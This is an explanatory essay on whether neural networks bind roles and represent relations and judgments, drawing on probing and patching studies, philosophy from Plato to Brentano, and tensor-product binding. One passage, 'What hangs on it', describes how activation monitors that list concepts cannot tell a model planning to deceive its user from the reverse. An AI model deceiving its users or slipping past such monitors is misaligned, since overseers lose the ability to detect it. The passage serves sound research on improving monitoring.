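# Do neural networks represent relations and judgments, or only features that occur together?

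## What is being asked: features, relations and judgments

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same concepts but describe different events. To understand either sentence, a reader has to know who bit whom. Artificial neural networks, which underlie today's language models and image recognisers, turn every input into long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such networks work internally, have become fairly good at finding single concepts in those lists. They know less about whether the lists also encode how the concepts are related, and even less about whether a network that encodes "the dog bit the man" in any sense takes it to be true.

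Before there were computers, some philosophers argued that a mind with only sensations, however many it had at once, would never make a judgment, because to judge is to claim something about the things sensed. Whether this argument applies to neural networks depends on what one thinks a judgment involves.

### Five things a system might do

A judgment that the dog bit the man has parts, and a system could have some of them and lack the rest.

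At minimum, a neural network could register features, meaning that its internal state differs depending on whether the input mentions dogs, men or biting. If it does nothing more, the features merely occur together, and "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" leave it in the same state.

Binding matches each role in an event with the participant that fills it. In the biting event, the roles are the biter and the bitten. Linguists call the one who acts the agent and the one acted upon the patient. Word order alone doesn't determine who fills which role, as *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows with sentences about a tiger and a panther. "The tiger punched the panther" and "the panther was punched by the tiger" have the same agent but the opposite order of nouns. "The panther punched the tiger" keeps the grammar of the first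 sentence and reverses the agent. A system that always took the first noun as the agent would get every passive sentence wrong.

A system might mark the dog as agent and the man as patient without representing the relation between them. It would then represent biting, licking and rescuing in the same way. To represent biting as a relation, it has to treat a dog biting a man and a cat biting a vet as instances of the same relation. It also has to infer what follows from that relation, such as that if the dog bit the man, the man has a bite wound and the dog may well have none.

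A proposition is a content that can be true or false. One sign that a system represents a proposition as a unit is that the system can deny it, make it the "if" of a conditional, or ask whether it holds. A list of active concepts is not enough to identify the proposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) writes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

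Affirmation is taking a proposition to be true. Someone can have "the dog bit the man" in mind because they believe it, hope for it, are supposing it for the sake of argument, or are repeating what a neighbour claimed. The proposition is the same in each case, and philosophers call the different stances toward it propositional attitudes. Chalmers uses "judgment" only for actively taking something to be true at a given moment, as opposed to a standing belief, which a person keeps while asleep. In a network, he would look for judgments in the activations, the numbers that change with each input, and for standing beliefs in the weights, the numbers set during training.

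### Three uses of "is"

Biting is an easy relation to notice because a verb names it. Many judgments depend on the smaller word "is", which has at least three uses.

"The cup is red" attributes a property to a thing. Logicians call this predication and write it *Red(c)*. (In a wider sense, predication also covers representing a thing as standing in a relation.) "A dog is an animal" places one class inside another, so that whatever is a dog is also an animal, written ∀x (*Dog(x)* → *Animal(x)*). "Hesperus is Phosphorus" states that two old names for the planet Venus, one for the evening star and one for the morning star, name the same object, written *h = p*. The website ontology.co describes these three uses of "is" as the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished them, along with a fourth that expresses existence, as in "God is".

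Frege's own test was whether a statement can be reversed. *Frege's Two Senses of 'Is'* (Mendelsohn, 1987) quotes at length a passage in which he observes that an equation can be reversed, but an object's falling under a concept cannot. If the morning star is Venus, then Venus is the morning star. The morning star is also a planet, but the concept "planet" does not fall under the morning star.

Some philosophers deny that the word "is" is ambiguous. Mendelsohn argues that "is Venus" and "is a planet" give us no more reason to infer two senses of "is" than "John saw Mary" and "John saw a girl" give us to infer two senses of "saw". McGinn, in *The Word “Is”*, reads "Hesperus is Phosphorus" as short for "Hesperus is identical to Phosphorus". On this reading, "is" attaches a property to Hesperus, as it does to the cup, and the property is being identical to Phosphorus. Both may be right about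 English, but Mendelsohn separates the number of senses of "is" from the question of whether identity and predication are different logical relations, and only the second question matters for a network.

The distinction matters because the three kinds of statement support different inferences. If Hesperus is Phosphorus, whatever is true of one is true of the other. If a dog is an animal, whatever is true of all animals is true of dogs, but much that is true of dogs, such as barking, is not true of other animals. If the cup is red and also chipped, nothing follows about redness. A strong association between two features is compatible with any of the three, or with none, as with "bread" and "butter", which go together very reliably although bread isn't butter.

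### Looking inside a network

A language model passes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a list of numbers called an activation vector. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, one of the older models that Denning and colleagues studied, there are 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total at every position. This total is called the residual stream, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes it as the channel that carries information through the model.

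Attention is the operation that moves information from one position to another. For each token, an attention head computes a weight for every token that token can draw on, then mixes in information from them in proportion to the weights. In most language models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so researchers who want a summary of a whole sentence often look at the full stop at its end.

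A feature, in the usual sense, is a property of the input that corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a toy example with two-number vectors. If the vector for *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], a network that represents "dogs jump" by adding its features holds their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Real vectors have thousands of entries and carry many features at once. The term is also used loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that the literature calls features: single neurons, directions, parts of a circuit, and entries in the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries.

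To find out whether an activation vector carries a given property, researchers train a probe. Suppose the property is whether the dog is the biter. They run the model on many sentences about dogs and bites, save the activation vector *h* from each, label each sentence yes or no, and fit a small classifier of the form

ŷ = g(*Wh* + *b*),

where the training sets only the probe's own numbers *W* and *b*, and *g* turns the score into an answer. The model stays as it was. If the probe then does well on sentences that it has not met, the property is decodable from *h*. With two equally common answers, guessing scores 0.5.

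A probe can score well without detecting the relation it was meant to test. Denning and colleagues point out that a probe comparing active with passive sentences could succeed by picking up the order of the nouns and the presence of the word "by", even if the model didn't represent agents or patients. They therefore wrote 1,200 sentences in twelve constructions, such as "it was the milk that the man gave to the woman". They trained classifiers on ten constructions to tell whether two sentences had the same agent and patient or had them reversed, and tested them on the other two. The classifiers mostly scored below 0.6 on the activation vectors of four models, but reached 0.79 on the attention weights of the best single head in BERT, a small model from 2018. So BERT did compute something about who acted on whom, and a search of only its activation vectors would have nearly missed it. All four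 models are old and small by present standards, so we can't assume that newer models would do as poorly. A low score also doesn't prove that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model contains the information and whether a linear probe, which can only add up weighted entries, can extract it.

### Why decoding is not enough

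If the probe succeeds, it shows that someone with access to the activations could work out who bit whom. Probing alone doesn't show whether the model uses that information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. One way to test this is to delete the information the probe found and see whether the model's performance suffers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that when Elazar and colleagues tried this in 2021, how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the task depended on it.

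*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an especially clear case in models that count the objects in a picture. Such a model cuts the picture into patches, treats each patch as a token, and gives its answer from one extra summary token. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the patches that contained objects, but those patches had no influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the object patches did influence the answer, but probes could barely read the count from them. The paper suggests that by the last layer attention has stopped passing the information to the summary token.

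Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses a representation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the activation at one point in the network with the saved one. The researcher measures how far this moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the test at other points. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so a patch that changes the answer has changed something related to which landmark is named.

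"The man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the man" make a good pair because they use the same words in a different order. One could copy an activation from the first sentence into the second and check whether the model now names the dog as the one that needs a vet. Patches later in the sentence are more informative, because a patch at the first noun changes both the noun and its role.

Patching can also miss components that matter, and which ones it misses depends on the direction of the copy. Restoring a working activation in a spoiled run tests whether that activation is enough to bring the behaviour back, while spoiling one activation in a working run tests whether the behaviour needs it. If two components must both work, restoring only one has no effect. If either is enough, spoiling one has no effect because the other still produces the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda add that real models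 sometimes contain backup components that compensate when others fail, and they cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. A patch that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part, and a positive result holds only for the kind of prompts used.

Probing and patching work best together. Chalmers connects them with two long-standing ideas about what makes an inner state represent something: that it carries information about the thing, and that the system uses it when dealing with the thing. His example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Using probes, the researchers could tell from the network's activations which squares held which colour of tile. When they changed an activation from "black here" to "white here", the network's moves changed to suit the altered board.

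### A different question from grounding

The question here is about predication, which is how terms combine to make a claim. Readers who know the debate about whether language models understand anything may expect the symbol grounding problem instead, which is how a symbol comes to be about something in the world. On the view that Chalmers reports as the most popular, a system represents water only if it has the right sort of causal connection to water. Either predication or this kind of connection can occur without the other. A smoke detector is reliably connected to smoke but predicates nothing of it. A person told that every blicket is a wug, and that the thing in the box is a blicket, can conclude that it is a wug without knowing what blickets are.

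### What hangs on it

The distinction matters for monitoring AI systems. Some researchers propose to watch a model's activations as it runs and raise an alarm when something dangerous appears. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, point out that a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. A monitor that lists *model*, *user*, *plan* and *deceive* produces the same list in both cases, though only the first is a reason to switch the model off.

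Dawlah and colleagues tested three open language models on sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. A probe on the full residual stream at the end of a sentence could tell agent from patient with an accuracy between 0.975 and 0.989. The same kind of probe had an accuracy between 0.573 and 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5, when it used only J-space, the part of the activation that a tool called the J-lens turns into a readable list of words. The model therefore contained information about who did what, but hardly any of it was in J-space. The high accuracy from the full stream holds only when the probe has trained on the same pair of nouns, so even this probe is not a general-purpose detector of who is deceiving whom. On a new pair, its accuracy at that position fell to 0.283, well below guessing, which the researchers attribute to the way they set up the probe.

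## The philosophical argument that sensing is not judging

The old argument about sensation and judgment starts with a person who sees a colour, hears a sound and can judge that the two are different. It isn't obvious whether that judgment is another sensation or something else.

### From Plato to William James

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1921), Socrates questions Theaetetus, a young man who has proposed that knowledge is perception. Socrates first gets him to agree that we see through our eyes, and that the eyes themselves don't do the seeing. If they did, Socrates argues, each of us would be like the wooden horse of Troy, with several senses inside and nothing to bring together what they perceive.

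Socrates then asks about thoughts that concern two senses at once. We can't hear a colour or see a sound, yet we can think that a colour and a sound both exist, that each is the same as itself and different from the other, and that together they are two. If we could test whether they were bitter, we would use the tongue, but Theaetetus can find no organ for existence, sameness, difference or number. He concludes that the soul considers these by itself. Even within a single sense, such as touch, we feel hardness and softness, but the soul has to compare them to find that they are opposites. Socrates adds that nobody can reach truth without grasping what *is*, which perception can't do, so perception can't be knowledge.

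In eighteenth-century France, the dispute was about judgment rather than knowledge, Plato's subject. Claude-Adrien Helvétius claimed in *De l'esprit* ("On the Mind", 1758) that judging is only feeling. When he judges that a toise, an old French measure of six feet, is different from a foot, he could equally say that he feels the two make different impressions on him. Jean-Jacques Rousseau objected in the margins of his copy that feeling this difference is not the same as measuring it, which means laying the foot along the toise in thought and counting how many times it fits. Likewise, he argued, comparing yellow with red is neither the sensation of yellow nor the sensation of red. Louis Dutens bought Rousseau's library and published the notes in *Lettres à Monsieur D.... B.... sur la réfutation du livre de l'Esprit* (1779).

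Rousseau gives the fuller version of the argument in *Emile* (1762), in a speech by a fictional priest, the Savoyard Vicar. "To see two objects at once is not to see their relations", the Vicar says. He can have a large stick and a small stick in mind without judging that one is smaller, just as he can see his whole hand without counting the fingers. A being that only sensed would sense each stick, or even the pair, but would never compare them. The Vicar thinks the ability to give meaning to the word "is" distinguishes an intelligent being.

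The French word is *est*, which an older English version, *Profession of Faith of a Savoyard Vicar*, translates as "exist". The "is" of "this stick is smaller" fits the passage better, since the Vicar's examples concern size and number.

The Vicar sometimes judges that the small stick is a third as long as the large one when it is really a quarter as long. He is never wrong that he senses what he senses, so the mistake must come from something he does with his sensations. He also points out that a being with five senses but no power to compare them could never find out that the thing it touches and the thing it sees are the same.

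Audidière (2016), in *Why do Helvétius' writings matter?*, shows that the dates don't fit the common reading of the speech as a reply to Helvétius, which Rousseau himself encouraged. Helvétius's *De l'esprit* came out in late July 1758, and in October Rousseau wrote that he had not yet read it. He probably read it in November, after he had drafted the first version of the speech. His target was the theory that judgment is passive, which he knew from the article "Évidence" in the *Encyclopédie*. François Quesnay wrote the article, though Rousseau guessed that it was by Condillac or Buffon. Audidière also finds that in his earliest notes on Helvétius, Rousseau never mentions the mind's activity and argues only from the fact that sensing, remembering and judging feel different from within. He brought in activity on a second reading, in a note that presents the whole dispute as having been about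 activity from the start.

Helvétius saw a few of the notes, though Audidière writes that he never read them. Dutens sent Helvétius copies of some of the most damaging ones and printed the reply that Helvétius wrote in November 1771.

In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), Kant claims that we can never receive the combination of several representations through the senses. He then asks what the word "is" adds, using weight as his example. Suppose someone feels heaviness whenever they lift a body. Association could take them only as far as "when I carry a body, I feel weight". "The body is heavy" goes further, because it places the heaviness in the body, whether or not anyone is lifting it. This is very close to the modern question about features that occur together, since on Kant's view two features could always accompany each other without that amounting to a judgment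 that one belongs to the other.

Kant's example is slightly awkward, because "when I carry a body, I feel weight" also expresses a judgment, though about the person lifting. A better example would be a creature that expects to feel weight whenever it lifts something but makes no judgment about the object or itself.

William James made the same kind of point about time in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), writing that a succession of feelings is not yet a feeling of succession. If someone sees lightning and then hears thunder, the first experience is over when the second begins. To experience the thunder as coming after the lightning, they need a state that takes in both. Another of James's examples could also apply to language models. If twelve men each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence, however hard they concentrate and however closely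 they stand together.

### The argument in steps

These writers differ on many points, and none gives the argument in exactly this form, but their claims fit together as follows.

1. A sensation registers a quality, such as a colour, a length or a weight, and having several sensations is no more than having each of them.
2. A relation between two things is not one of these qualities, nor all of them together.
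3. So no collection of sensations registers a relation.
4. To judge is to represent things as related.
5. Judgments can be false and sensations can't.
6. Relating things is something a mind does, whereas sensations are something it receives.
7. So a being that only has sensations never judges.

The conclusion follows from the first four lines. The lines on error and activity are separate arguments for it, and mostly Rousseau's.

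### Whether we perceive relations

Line 1 is probably false of human perception. James himself rejected it. He thought we have a feeling of *and*, *if* and *by* as much as a feeling of blue or cold, and that philosophers overlook these feelings because language has no good names for them.

Psychologists have since found experimental evidence that supports him. Alon Hafri and Chaz Firestone (2021), in *The perception of relations*, review studies suggesting that the visual system itself picks out relations such as one thing containing another, supporting it, or causing it to move. For example, if a disc slides up to a second disc and stops, and the second immediately moves off, people see the first one launch the second. Martin Rolfs and colleagues (2013), in *Visual adaptation of the perception of causality*, had people watch a long run of such collisions and then judge ambiguous ones. Afterwards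 people saw fewer launches, much as staring at a waterfall changes how we see motion afterwards. This happened only when the test display fell on the same part of the retina as the earlier collisions, whereas a conclusion reached by reasoning shouldn't depend on where on the retina the discs appear.

Another experiment, by Hafri, John Trueswell and Brent Strickland, is closer to the example of the dog and the man. They showed people a series of photographs in which one person was doing something to another, and asked only which side a particular person was on. Who was acting on whom didn't matter to the task, but people still answered more slowly when that person had switched from agent to patient since the last photograph. The participants had evidently registered the roles without being asked to.

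So if "sensation" means ordinary perception, the claim that sensations register no relations is wrong. Defining a sensation as a single isolated quality avoids this objection, but then the argument applies only to animals that have nothing but sensations, and it is doubtful that any exist.

These experiments count slightly less against Plato's example than against Rousseau's, because they all test vision and Plato compares a colour with a sound. But brains also seem to start relating sights to sounds at an early stage. Animals have nerve cells that respond much more strongly when a flash and a noise come from the same place than when they come from different places. Plato was therefore wrong to assume that the senses are combined only in thought, although the cells' response isn't a judgment that the flash and the noise are different things.

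### Whether comparing is more than having two sensations

In the letter that Dutens printed, Helvétius defended himself using the example of two samples of yellow cloth or paint. He wrote that comparing them means looking at one and then the other. The darker sample sends fewer rays of a certain kind to the eye and so produces a weaker sensation. Judging that it is darker is only putting this into words. Audidière describes three steps in Helvétius's account: attention, comparison and naming. None of them requires a faculty other than sensitivity.

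This reply is incomplete. A person who looks from one sample to the other has one sensation after another, which is the situation James described. To judge that one is darker, they have to remember the first while looking at the second, and then register how the two differ. Helvétius accepts the need for memory, writing that comparison is impossible without it. But remembering one yellow while seeing another only gives the person two yellows, and something still has to respond to the difference between them. Rousseau was right about that, and I see no reason why Helvétius couldn't have agreed and insisted that this something was a physical process.

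Étienne Bonnot de Condillac has a better reply, because he tries to show how judging could develop out of sensing. In the *Traité des Sensations* (1754) he imagines a statue that acquires one sense at a time. Its hand happens to close on a flower. As its arm moves, the statue notices that one of its feelings, the smell, is stronger when the flower is near its face. It repeats the movement on purpose and begins to suspect that the flower causes the feeling. In time it judges that the smell is in the flower, and with habit this judgment blends with the sensation until the statue can't tell them apart.

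Kant would say that Condillac simply assumes the important step, from "I have this feeling when the flower is near" to "the smell is in the flower", and that seems fair. But Condillac's story undermines Rousseau's early appeal to what judging feels like from within. If practice can make a judgment feel like a sensation, then how a mental state feels is a poor guide to whether it is a judgment or a sensation.

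### Seeing a relation and judging that it holds

Tyler Burge and Ned Block, two recent philosophers of perception, accept that perception represents things as having properties but deny that perceiving is judging. We therefore can't conclude that Helvétius was right just because we perceive relations.

Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that the content of a perception resembles the phrase "that red cup" more than the sentence "that cup is red". The phrase picks out a cup and attributes redness to it. That attribution can be wrong, for instance if the cup is white and the light is red. But nobody can deny "that red cup", put it after "if", or draw it as a conclusion, because it is not a complete claim. Block argues in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that babies between about six and eleven months old perceive red without having the concept *red*. His evidence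 is that they see colours in categories much as adults do, yet show little sign of being able to use colour in thinking about objects. Both views are contested, and some philosophers hold that perception has propositional content.

If Burge and Block are right, the requirement in line 4 is too weak, because a system can represent one thing as supporting another, correctly or incorrectly, without having anything it could deny or reason from.

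Their view also undermines Rousseau's argument from error. The Vicar is right that it is never false that he senses what he senses, but it is also never false that he judges what he judges. The argument works only if a perception cannot misrepresent the sticks, but it can. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer than the other, which is a perceptual error about a relation.

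The same illusion provides a better argument for Rousseau's conclusion than the one he gave. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as longer while judging that they are equal. If judging were only putting into words what one feels, as Helvétius thought, this person would judge that the lines are unequal. So judging that a relation holds is different from perceiving it, even for relations we can perceive.

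### Whether judging has to be active

Kant draws the most explicit contrast between a passive and an active part of the mind. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he traces knowledge to two sources, the capacity to receive impressions and the power to use them to think of an object. He calls the second spontaneity.

A process is active in a weak sense if its output is more than a copy of its input, and in a strong sense if somebody performs it and could have done otherwise. Rousseau needs the strong sense. The Vicar says that he can't choose whether to sense but can choose how closely to examine what he senses, and he then argues that free action can't come from matter. But the example of the sticks shows at most that comparing is active in the weak sense. Comparing their lengths requires a step beyond sensing them, and nothing in the example requires that step to be free.

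There is also good reason to think that judging is often involuntary. Someone who looks at a broom and a matchstick can't help judging that the broom is longer. Helvétius thought that we compare things only because we have an interest in doing so, that this interest ultimately comes from pleasure and pain, and that a being without feelings would never compare anything. This may be too simple as psychology, but it coherently explains how we could compare things without free will. Rousseau's first objections to Helvétius didn't rely on the claim that the mind is active when it judges, so his case for separating sensing from judging depends on that claim less than he later suggested.

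### Whether judging is relating at all

David Hume and Franz Brentano attack the argument from the other side. Both deny that to judge is to put ideas together.

Hume observes in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that the judgment "God is" doesn't combine the idea of God with an idea of existence. He holds that thinking of something and thinking of it as existing are the same thought, so a judgment may contain only one idea. He also describes two people who read the same book, one as history and the other as a novel. They have the same ideas in the same order, but only the first believes them. Hume argues that belief can't be an extra idea that the first reader adds, because we can join any ideas we like and would then be able to believe whatever we liked. He concludes that believing is a manner of having an idea, livelier and firmer than merely thinking of it.

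But a good novel is often livelier than a dull history that its reader believes completely. Hume saw that his account was incomplete. In an appendix he published in 1740, he calls belief a feeling he can't fully explain.

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano argues that to judge is to accept or reject something one has in mind. To judge that some person is sick is to accept a sick person, and to judge that no stone is alive is to reject a living stone. Someone who thinks there are living stones and someone who thinks there are none have the same thing in mind but take different attitudes to it. Combining *living* with *stone* is therefore not enough for a judgment, and the simplest judgments, such as "it is raining", don't require combining concepts.

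I think Brentano is right that combining is not judging, but his theory doesn't remove the need to represent relations. In his terms, someone who judges that the dog bit the man accepts a dog that bit a man. That person still has to have in mind a dog that bit a man, and not a man that bit a dog. His theory places the relation in the thing judged rather than in the act of judging, but we still have to explain how the person represents it.

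### What applies to neural networks

Parts of the argument apply only to a being whose whole mental life is a list of intensities, such as amounts of yellow and hardness in different places. These parts are lines 1 and 3 and the strict contrast between receiving and doing. Some stages of a neural network fit this description. An image recogniser starts from a list of brightness values, and a language model starts by looking up a vector for each token that doesn't depend on the other tokens. If the language model then only added these vectors, it would be in the position of James's twelve men. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a related objection to neural networks in 1988.

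But networks compute with their inputs, and even a very small one can do what Rousseau says a purely sensitive being can't. Let *a* be the length of the left-hand stick and *b* the length of the right-hand one, and take a unit that computes

*u* = max(0, *a* − *b*).

When the left-hand stick has length 8 and the right-hand stick has length 2, *u* is 6. If the sticks are exchanged, *u* is 0. With lengths of 10 and 4, *u* is 6 again, because the unit responds only to how much longer the left-hand stick is. A second unit can compute *v* = max(0, *b* − *a*). The sum *u* + *v* is zero when the lengths are equal and positive otherwise, so together the two units distinguish sameness from difference, which Theaetetus could find no organ for perceiving.

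A defender of Rousseau could correctly reply that the 6 is another intensity, and that the network now has three numbers in its list instead of two. But a number can carry information about a relation, just as it can about a colour. Whether it represents the relation for the network depends on whether later stages use it that way. The argument does not rule this out, and such use involves no free or immaterial agent.

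Transformers constantly make comparisons like this. An attention head sets its weights by scoring how well a vector at one position matches a vector at another, so transformers are far from Rousseau's description of a being that senses each object separately. This may also be why Denning and colleagues had more success with BERT's attention weights than with its activation vectors. But a comparison that the network uses to move information doesn't necessarily represent the relation that the sentence describes. For example, a head that matches "bit" with "dog" may or may not help represent the dog as the biter.

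Once we remove the passive list and the free agent from the old argument, three requirements remain for anything that is supposed to judge.

**Relating** requires the system to have a state that depends on how things stand to each other, not only on which things are present. The two small units above do this for one pair of sticks. They don't represent *longer than* in general, because a network built this way would need new units for a pair of pencils, and nothing would connect those units to the old ones.

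To represent a relation, a network has to represent which thing has which role in it (**role assignment**). Sameness and difference, Plato's examples, are symmetric, so they don't show this need. If the colour is different from the sound, the sound is different from the colour. Roles do matter for Rousseau's sticks and for the dog that bit the man. In the example, the sum *u* + *v* relates the sticks without assigning roles, since it is the same when the sticks swap places. The separate units *u* and *v* do assign roles, but only if one stick is always on the left and the other always on the right. A reader of English has to assign roles even though "dog" and "man" can appear anywhere in a sentence.

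Judging requires **commitment**, which means taking things to be the way they are represented. The unit *u* would give 6 for sticks in a photograph, a cartoon or a thought experiment. A language model could build the same representation from "the dog bit the man" and "suppose the dog bit the man". Kant's "is" marks the difference between representing something and taking it to be so. Hume's two readers show that more detail about the relation doesn't produce commitment, because the reader of the novel already has every detail. Hume suggested that a believed idea is livelier, which would be the easiest difference to look for in a network because a livelier idea might simply be a larger activation. But a vivid fiction can produce a stronger response than a dull fact. Looking at what the system does next is more promising, for instance whether it relies on the dog having bitten the man when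 someone later asks who needs a doctor.

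## Why adding features together loses who did what to whom

A network that combines features only by adding their vectors can't assign roles. Suppose the vectors for *dog*, *man* and *bite* are (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 0). They add up to (4, 2, 3) for both "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", because the order of addition makes no difference.

Vectors with thousands of entries have the same problem. Later processing can't repair it, because the next layer receives the same vector in both cases and so must produce the same output. If the network has no other information, it will name the same victim both times, and a probe can do no better than chance. The loss would also matter in arithmetic and logic. As McCoy and colleagues point out, 4 − 7 has the same parts as 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" has the same parts as "if Q, then P".

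Weighting the features partly solves this problem. If the network counts the agent double, the two sentences give different sums, (5, 2, 5) and (4, 3, 4). But a feature's weight may already represent something else, such as the network's confidence that a dog is present. A biting dog that the network only half recognises could then be mistaken for the victim.

### Red squares and blue circles

The same problem arises with objects and their properties. Suppose four numbers stand for red, blue, square and circle, in that order. A red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1), so a picture of both gives (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue square and a red circle are (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), which also add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). The sum therefore doesn't show which color goes with which shape, although each object alone would be unambiguous.

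Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, use a red apple and a green pear to show that adding features together loses which feature belongs to which object. They credit Frank Rosenblatt with noticing a simple form of this problem in neural networks in 1961. Christoph von der Malsburg, who studied it in brains, called it the superposition catastrophe. It is one case of the binding problem, which is how a system keeps together the pieces of information that belong together. Neuroscientists, for example, ask how the brain ties a colour to a shape or picks one voice out of a crowd.

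Giving each object its own set of features would keep track of which features belong to which object. But if "red" for the first object has nothing in common with "red" for the second, the network can't easily detect that the two have the same colour. Greff and colleagues therefore want objects to have separate representations in a common format. One way to do this is to give each object a slot, a separate vector with the same layout as the others. If each slot is reserved for a category, with one for squares and one for circles, the network can't represent two circles. Slots that can hold any object avoid this problem, but the network then has to assign objects to slots.

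A transformer already has something like slots, because it keeps a vector for every token. While "dog" and "man" stay at their own positions, the network doesn't have to add them together. The difficulty comes when one position has to hold information about the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues studied the vector at the full stop after sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", in seven open language models. They trained a separate network to rebuild the sentence from that vector alone, and it did so perfectly at every layer they tried. Any of the nouns could be subject or object, so the vector can't be a plain sum of the words.

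### Multiplying a filler by its role

The simplest repair would be to add a vector for each role, but this also fails because *dog* + *agent* + *man* + *patient* is the same sum as *man* + *agent* + *dog* + *patient*. Adding a tag to each word works only while the tagged words have separate vectors. They do in the models studied in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), which found that matching tags link an entity to its attribute.

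Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, proposed multiplying instead. In his scheme, first presented in 1987, each role and each filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to its role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranges the results in a grid, an operation called the tensor product and written ⊗. One then adds up the grids for all the pairs.

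Let *dog* be (1, 0) and *man* be (0, 1), and let *agent* be (1, 0) and *patient* be (0, 1). Then *dog* ⊗ *agent* is a 2×2 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and *man* ⊗ *patient* has its only 1 in the bottom right corner. Their sum represents the dog biting the man. The matrix for the man biting the dog has its 1s in the other two corners.

| | Dog bites man: agent | Dog bites man: patient | Man bites dog: agent | Man bites dog: patient |
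|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number of filler | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second number of filler | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To find out who did the biting, we multiply the grid by the agent vector. For the first event, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for the dog. The same calculation on the second event gives (0, 1), the vector for the man. Smolensky's followers call this step unbinding. The verb can also have its own role, and the same method works for sentences that need more roles, such as "Mary gave the book to John", the example in *Learning to See Analogies* (2020).

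With these role vectors, the grid is two slots side by side, one for the agent and one for the patient. The role vectors can also overlap. If *patient* is (1, 1) and *agent* is still (1, 0), the dog biting the man gives a grid with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying the grid by (1, −1), which picks out *agent* and cancels *patient*, returns (1, 0), the dog. Exact recovery requires only that the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If *agent* and *patient* have the same vector, both events give the same grid, just as they give the same sum when we add features.

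Tensor products take up a lot of room. Binding fillers of 4,096 numbers to ten roles of ten numbers each produces 40,960 numbers, ten times what the smaller Llama 2 model holds at a position. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow for a further step that compresses the grid and mixes its entries:

*E* = *W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*,

where *fᵢ* is a filler, *rᵢ* is its role, and *W* and *b* are fixed numbers. Someone reading the list *E* would see no sign of a grid, though a network could still make use of it.

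Other schemes keep the vectors short from the start. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* describes one that binds a role to its filler by multiplying their vectors entry by entry. Multiplying by the role again undoes the binding. If *agent* is (1, −1, 1, −1) and *dog* is (1, 1, −1, −1), their product is (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying that by *agent* gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which is *dog*. When one vector holds several pairs, the recovered filler contains some noise. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major schemes of this kind are special cases of their formula, so a good fit to the formula doesn't show which one a network uses.

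### Joint features and two bites at once

Adding features loses roles when each feature stands for a filler alone, but a sum can keep them if each feature stands for a filler in a particular role. For example, a network could have one feature for *dog-as-agent* and another for *dog-as-patient*, and likewise for the man. Adding *dog-as-agent* to *man-as-patient* then gives a different result from adding *man-as-agent* to *dog-as-patient*. Each of the four grid positions in the table above could be one of these joint features.

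A network that uses joint features must learn each combination separately. With 10,000 nouns and 50 roles, it would need 500,000 joint features, whereas a tensor product needs only 10,050 vectors, one for each noun and each role. For this reason, McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to rely on joint features alone. Researchers may still find joint features because of the tools they use. A standard sparse autoencoder can only add its features together, so it needs a separate feature to tell "Starbucks" from a mere mention of stars and coffee, as Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) point out in *PolySAE*.

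Both codes fail when there are two events of the same kind. If the dog bites the man and the man bites the dog, adding the two grids puts a 1 in all four positions. If the dog bites itself and the man bites himself, adding the grids gives the same result, because the dog and the man are again each both agent and patient. Asking for the agent returns (1, 1), dog plus man, in either case, so we can't tell who bit whom.

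The network needs to mark which event each role belongs to. It can bind each filler to both a role and an index for the event, as in *dog* ⊗ *agent* ⊗ *first bite*. The sum then keeps a separate grid for each bite, so one can select a bite and then read out its agent. Roles such as "agent of the first bite" would also work.

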